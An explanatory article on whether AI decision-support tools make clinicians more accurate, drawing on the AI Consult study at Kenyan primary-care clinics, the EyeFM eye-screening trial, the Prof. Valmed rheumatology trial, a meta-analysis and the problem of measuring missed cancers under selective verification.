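| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 8% |

A radiologist in the study would learn within an hour or two that the flags are nearly always right. In the screening program, a radiologist who reads 250 mammograms a week would see about 14 flags, and only one would mark a cancer.

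This could change how radiologists respond to the flags. For example, a radiologist who trusts the flags might recall 90% of the flagged women who have cancer and 10% of those who don't, while a warier one might recall only 60% and 2%.

| Reader | Flags handled correctly in the study | Flags handled correctly in screening | Flagged cancers dismissed in screening | False flags leading to recall in screening |
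|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 90% | 4.5 | 50 |
| Wary | 62% | 95% | 18 | 10 |

The wary reader does much worse in the study but is right more often in screening, where almost every flag is false. Radiologists who notice how often they are right to dismiss a flag could therefore become warier, even though the wary reader dismisses 13.5 more cancers and spares only about three healthy women a recall for each extra cancer dismissed.

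The example doesn't show that radiologists do change in this way, but a reader study with an enriched case set can't rule it out.

A flag is more likely to be correct where the disease is more common. At a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, two-thirds of the same AI's flags would be correct.

### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Mistakes in primary care are much more common than cancers in screening, so an alert about a mistake is more likely to be right. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most primary care in Kenya.

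AI Consult used GPT-4o to check the patient's electronic record as the clinician filled it in. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. Clinicians could ignore the yellow bell but had to read the red alert before continuing, and they still made every decision.

Penda gave some of its clinicians access to AI assistance and compared their visits with those of clinicians without it. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the notes.

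| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Preventing one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% relative reduction, about 35% of visits without AI contained a diagnostic error, compared with 29% of visits with AI. The AI prevented a useful number of errors, but most still occurred.

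The physicians judged the notes without seeing the patients, which may have exaggerated the benefit. AI Consult also prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so a clinician who made the right diagnosis for good reasons but wrote little down might look more competent with AI even though the diagnosis was no better.

Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and others for Penda, which built the tool. The researchers also had language models rate the visits, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger reduction in diagnostic errors (19%) than the physicians' ratings did. The physicians' figure is safer to rely on, because a language model may give higher ratings to notes that another model helped to improve.

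### An eye screening trial in China

A trial of EyeFM, an AI trained on 14.5 million eye images and accompanying clinical text, found a much larger effect. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers enrolled 668 patients and randomly assigned 16 ophthalmologists at one Chinese screening center to work with or without EyeFM. Experts determined the correct diagnoses.

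Ophthalmologists with EyeFM correctly diagnosed 92.2% of patients, compared with 75.4% for those without it. Their referral decisions improved by a similar amount. An earlier laboratory reader study with 44 ophthalmologists from six countries also found that EyeFM helped.

A chance difference in skill between the two groups is unlikely to explain the whole gap in accuracy, even though each group had only eight ophthalmologists. If ophthalmologists' accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between two random groups of eight would have a standard error of 5 points. The observed gap was almost 17 points.

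The conditions favored the AI. The center screened people at high risk, so disease was probably more common than in the general population, and EyeFM mainly covers common retinal diseases. EyeFM was better than the ophthalmologists at detecting abnormal retinas and worse at confirming normal ones, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

### Certified software that saved time

Regulatory approval for medical use doesn't guarantee that a product will make doctors more accurate. Prof. Valmed, a language model system, received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025. In the ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted in August 2026, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written rheumatology cases. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use Prof. Valmed, while the others could use any resource except language models.

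| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis listed first, before any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Right diagnosis listed first, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis in top three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

*AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, 2026) gives the results before help, and *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (MedPage Today, 2026) gives the rest. Neither difference in accuracy after help was statistically significant, but the difference in time was.

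Prof. Valmed may not have been accurate enough to help. On its own, it listed the right diagnosis first only 33.3% of the time, the same rate as the physicians who used it. Those physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, so it was still much higher than their accuracy.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The percentages are consistent with 42 correct answers out of 126 with Prof. Valmed and 42 out of 120 without it, and a rough confidence interval for the difference runs from −14 to 10 percentage points. The three cases were also a tiny sample of rheumatology, all taken from published reports of rare or unusual illness. If the software had done well on one more of them, the result could have been quite different.

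The software is sold for clinical use, but this was a laboratory study. Physicians in a clinic might use the time saved to examine patients more thoroughly or to see more of them, and the study can't show which.

### Five trials and a doubtful average

*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five studies that it classifies as randomized trials, four of them in radiology. It reports an average improvement of 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.362), which is small and barely statistically significant. Without the study with the largest effect, the average fell to 0.14 and was no longer significant. The prediction interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.60, so AI could make doctors less accurate in a new setting.

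Even this cautious result may be unreliable, because the review's numbers are inconsistent. It gives an average effect of 0.381 for the four trials of deep learning and 0.022 for the fifth trial, which had only 58 physicians. If the fifth trial counted as much as each of the other four, the overall average would be about 0.31, not the reported 0.18. The review also describes one trial as a study of chest X-rays, but the trial's title in the reference list is about bleeding in the brain.

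The review therefore adds little to the individual trials. Its total of 12,657 participants mixes patients in some trials with physicians in another.

### Working with a patient in the room

The timing of advice matters more when a doctor is treating a patient. In an early design, AI Consult checked the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda moved the checks to when the clinician finished typing in a part of the record. It also chose a faster model over a slower one that reasoned better.

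Doctors reading cases in an experiment don't have to tell anyone that the plan has changed, and they usually don't have other patients waiting. Researchers can imitate some of that time pressure. In Rosbach's pathology study, a countdown made participants move further towards the AI's answer. In a clinic, a doctor who is short of time could instead close the AI's alert without reading it.

Access to the patient can make the AI's advice more useful. If AI Consult pointed out that a vital sign was missing, the clinician could measure it. Someone working from a written case can't take the patient's temperature or ask another question. At Penda, history-taking errors fell the most in relative terms, a benefit that can't show up in a study that supplies the history in advance.

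The patient gives the doctor information that the AI doesn't have. AI Consult received only what the clinician had typed. If a clinician saw that a child was playing happily but didn't write it down, the AI might warn of a serious illness that the clinician had good reason to doubt.

Many reader studies show every reader the AI's answer for every case, whereas doctors at work can often choose whether to ask for it. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. When Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of those cases, it rated 85 of the AI's responses at least 4 out of 5. The team also found many cases in which clinicians hadn't acted on correct advice.

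If an AI prevents errors in 10% of the visits in which clinicians consult it, and they consult it in 60% of visits, it will prevent errors in only 6% of all visits. Less of the AI's benefit would be lost if clinicians mostly consulted it on cases they found difficult. For example, radiologists in Agarwal's study benefited from AI when they were unsure but not when they were confident that a finding was absent.

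With automatic alerts, clinicians don't have to ask the AI for advice, but they can still ignore it. Penda found that clinicians might begin to ignore alerts if there were too many, and it relaxed the rules on incomplete histories after they set off too many red alerts. Even so, clinicians in the 2026 primary care trial described earlier did not fully follow most red alerts.

### Growing familiar with the software

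Doctors may use an AI for years in a clinic but only for a few hours in a reader study. At Penda, the benefit grew after an initial period. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the first draft set off a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that caused the alerts.

That is plausible, but clinicians may also have learned which words or details would satisfy the software. Familiarity could explain the growing benefit, but so could Penda's active encouragement to use the tool, which began at the same time. Comparing clinics with and without that encouragement would separate the two effects.

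Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography did not become useful as radiologists gained experience with it. AI Consult may have differed because it gave a reason for its warning and suggested an action while the patient was still there, so a clinician could often check at once whether the advice made sense. A radiologist who dismisses a CAD mark may not find out for years, if ever, whether it was a cancer.

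### When only suspicious cases get a definitive test

Researchers have the same difficulty finding out who was right. In breast screening, normally only women with suspicious mammograms have a biopsy. This *selective verification* makes missed disease hard to count.

Lehman and colleagues used cancer registries to find women who were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months of a normal mammogram, or before their next screening if that was sooner. A mammogram that missed a slow-growing cancer therefore counted as a correct negative result if nobody found the cancer in that time.

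This can hide a real benefit of AI. Suppose 60 women in a screening program have cancer. Without AI, radiologists find 42 of the cancers, 6 more are diagnosed within a year, and 12 stay undetected. With AI, radiologists also find 6 of the 12 that would have stayed undetected.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 42 | 48 |
| Came to light within a year | 6 | 6 |
| Stayed hidden | 12 | 6 |
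| True sensitivity | 70% (42 of 60) | 80% (48 of 60) |
| Measured sensitivity | 87.5% (42 of 48) | 88.9% (48 of 54) |

The AI raises true sensitivity by 10 points but measured sensitivity by only 1.4, because each hidden cancer it helps to find adds one to both the number of cancers found and the number known to exist.

The number of cancers found per 1,000 women avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing how many were missed. In the example it would rise by 14%. In Lehman's study it was 4.1 both with and without CAD, so hidden cancers are unlikely to have concealed a large benefit. But the detection rate also rises if radiologists find more growths that would never have caused harm, and it can differ between groups simply because one has more cancer.

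Longer follow-up would reveal more of the missed cancers, although some cancers found years later may have developed after the original screening. Researchers could instead give a definitive test to a random sample of people with negative results. In a program of 10,000 women like the one above, they would have to test roughly 800 of these women to find one missed cancer if the screening was done without AI. If it was done with AI and they sampled only women who stayed well for a year, they would have to test about twice as many.

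Random checks are more practical when errors are common, as they were at Penda. Physicians there could assess visits whether or not the AI had raised an alert, but they had only the notes to judge from. If a clinician diagnosed a viral infection in a patient who had malaria and never ordered a malaria test, the notes might look reasonable.
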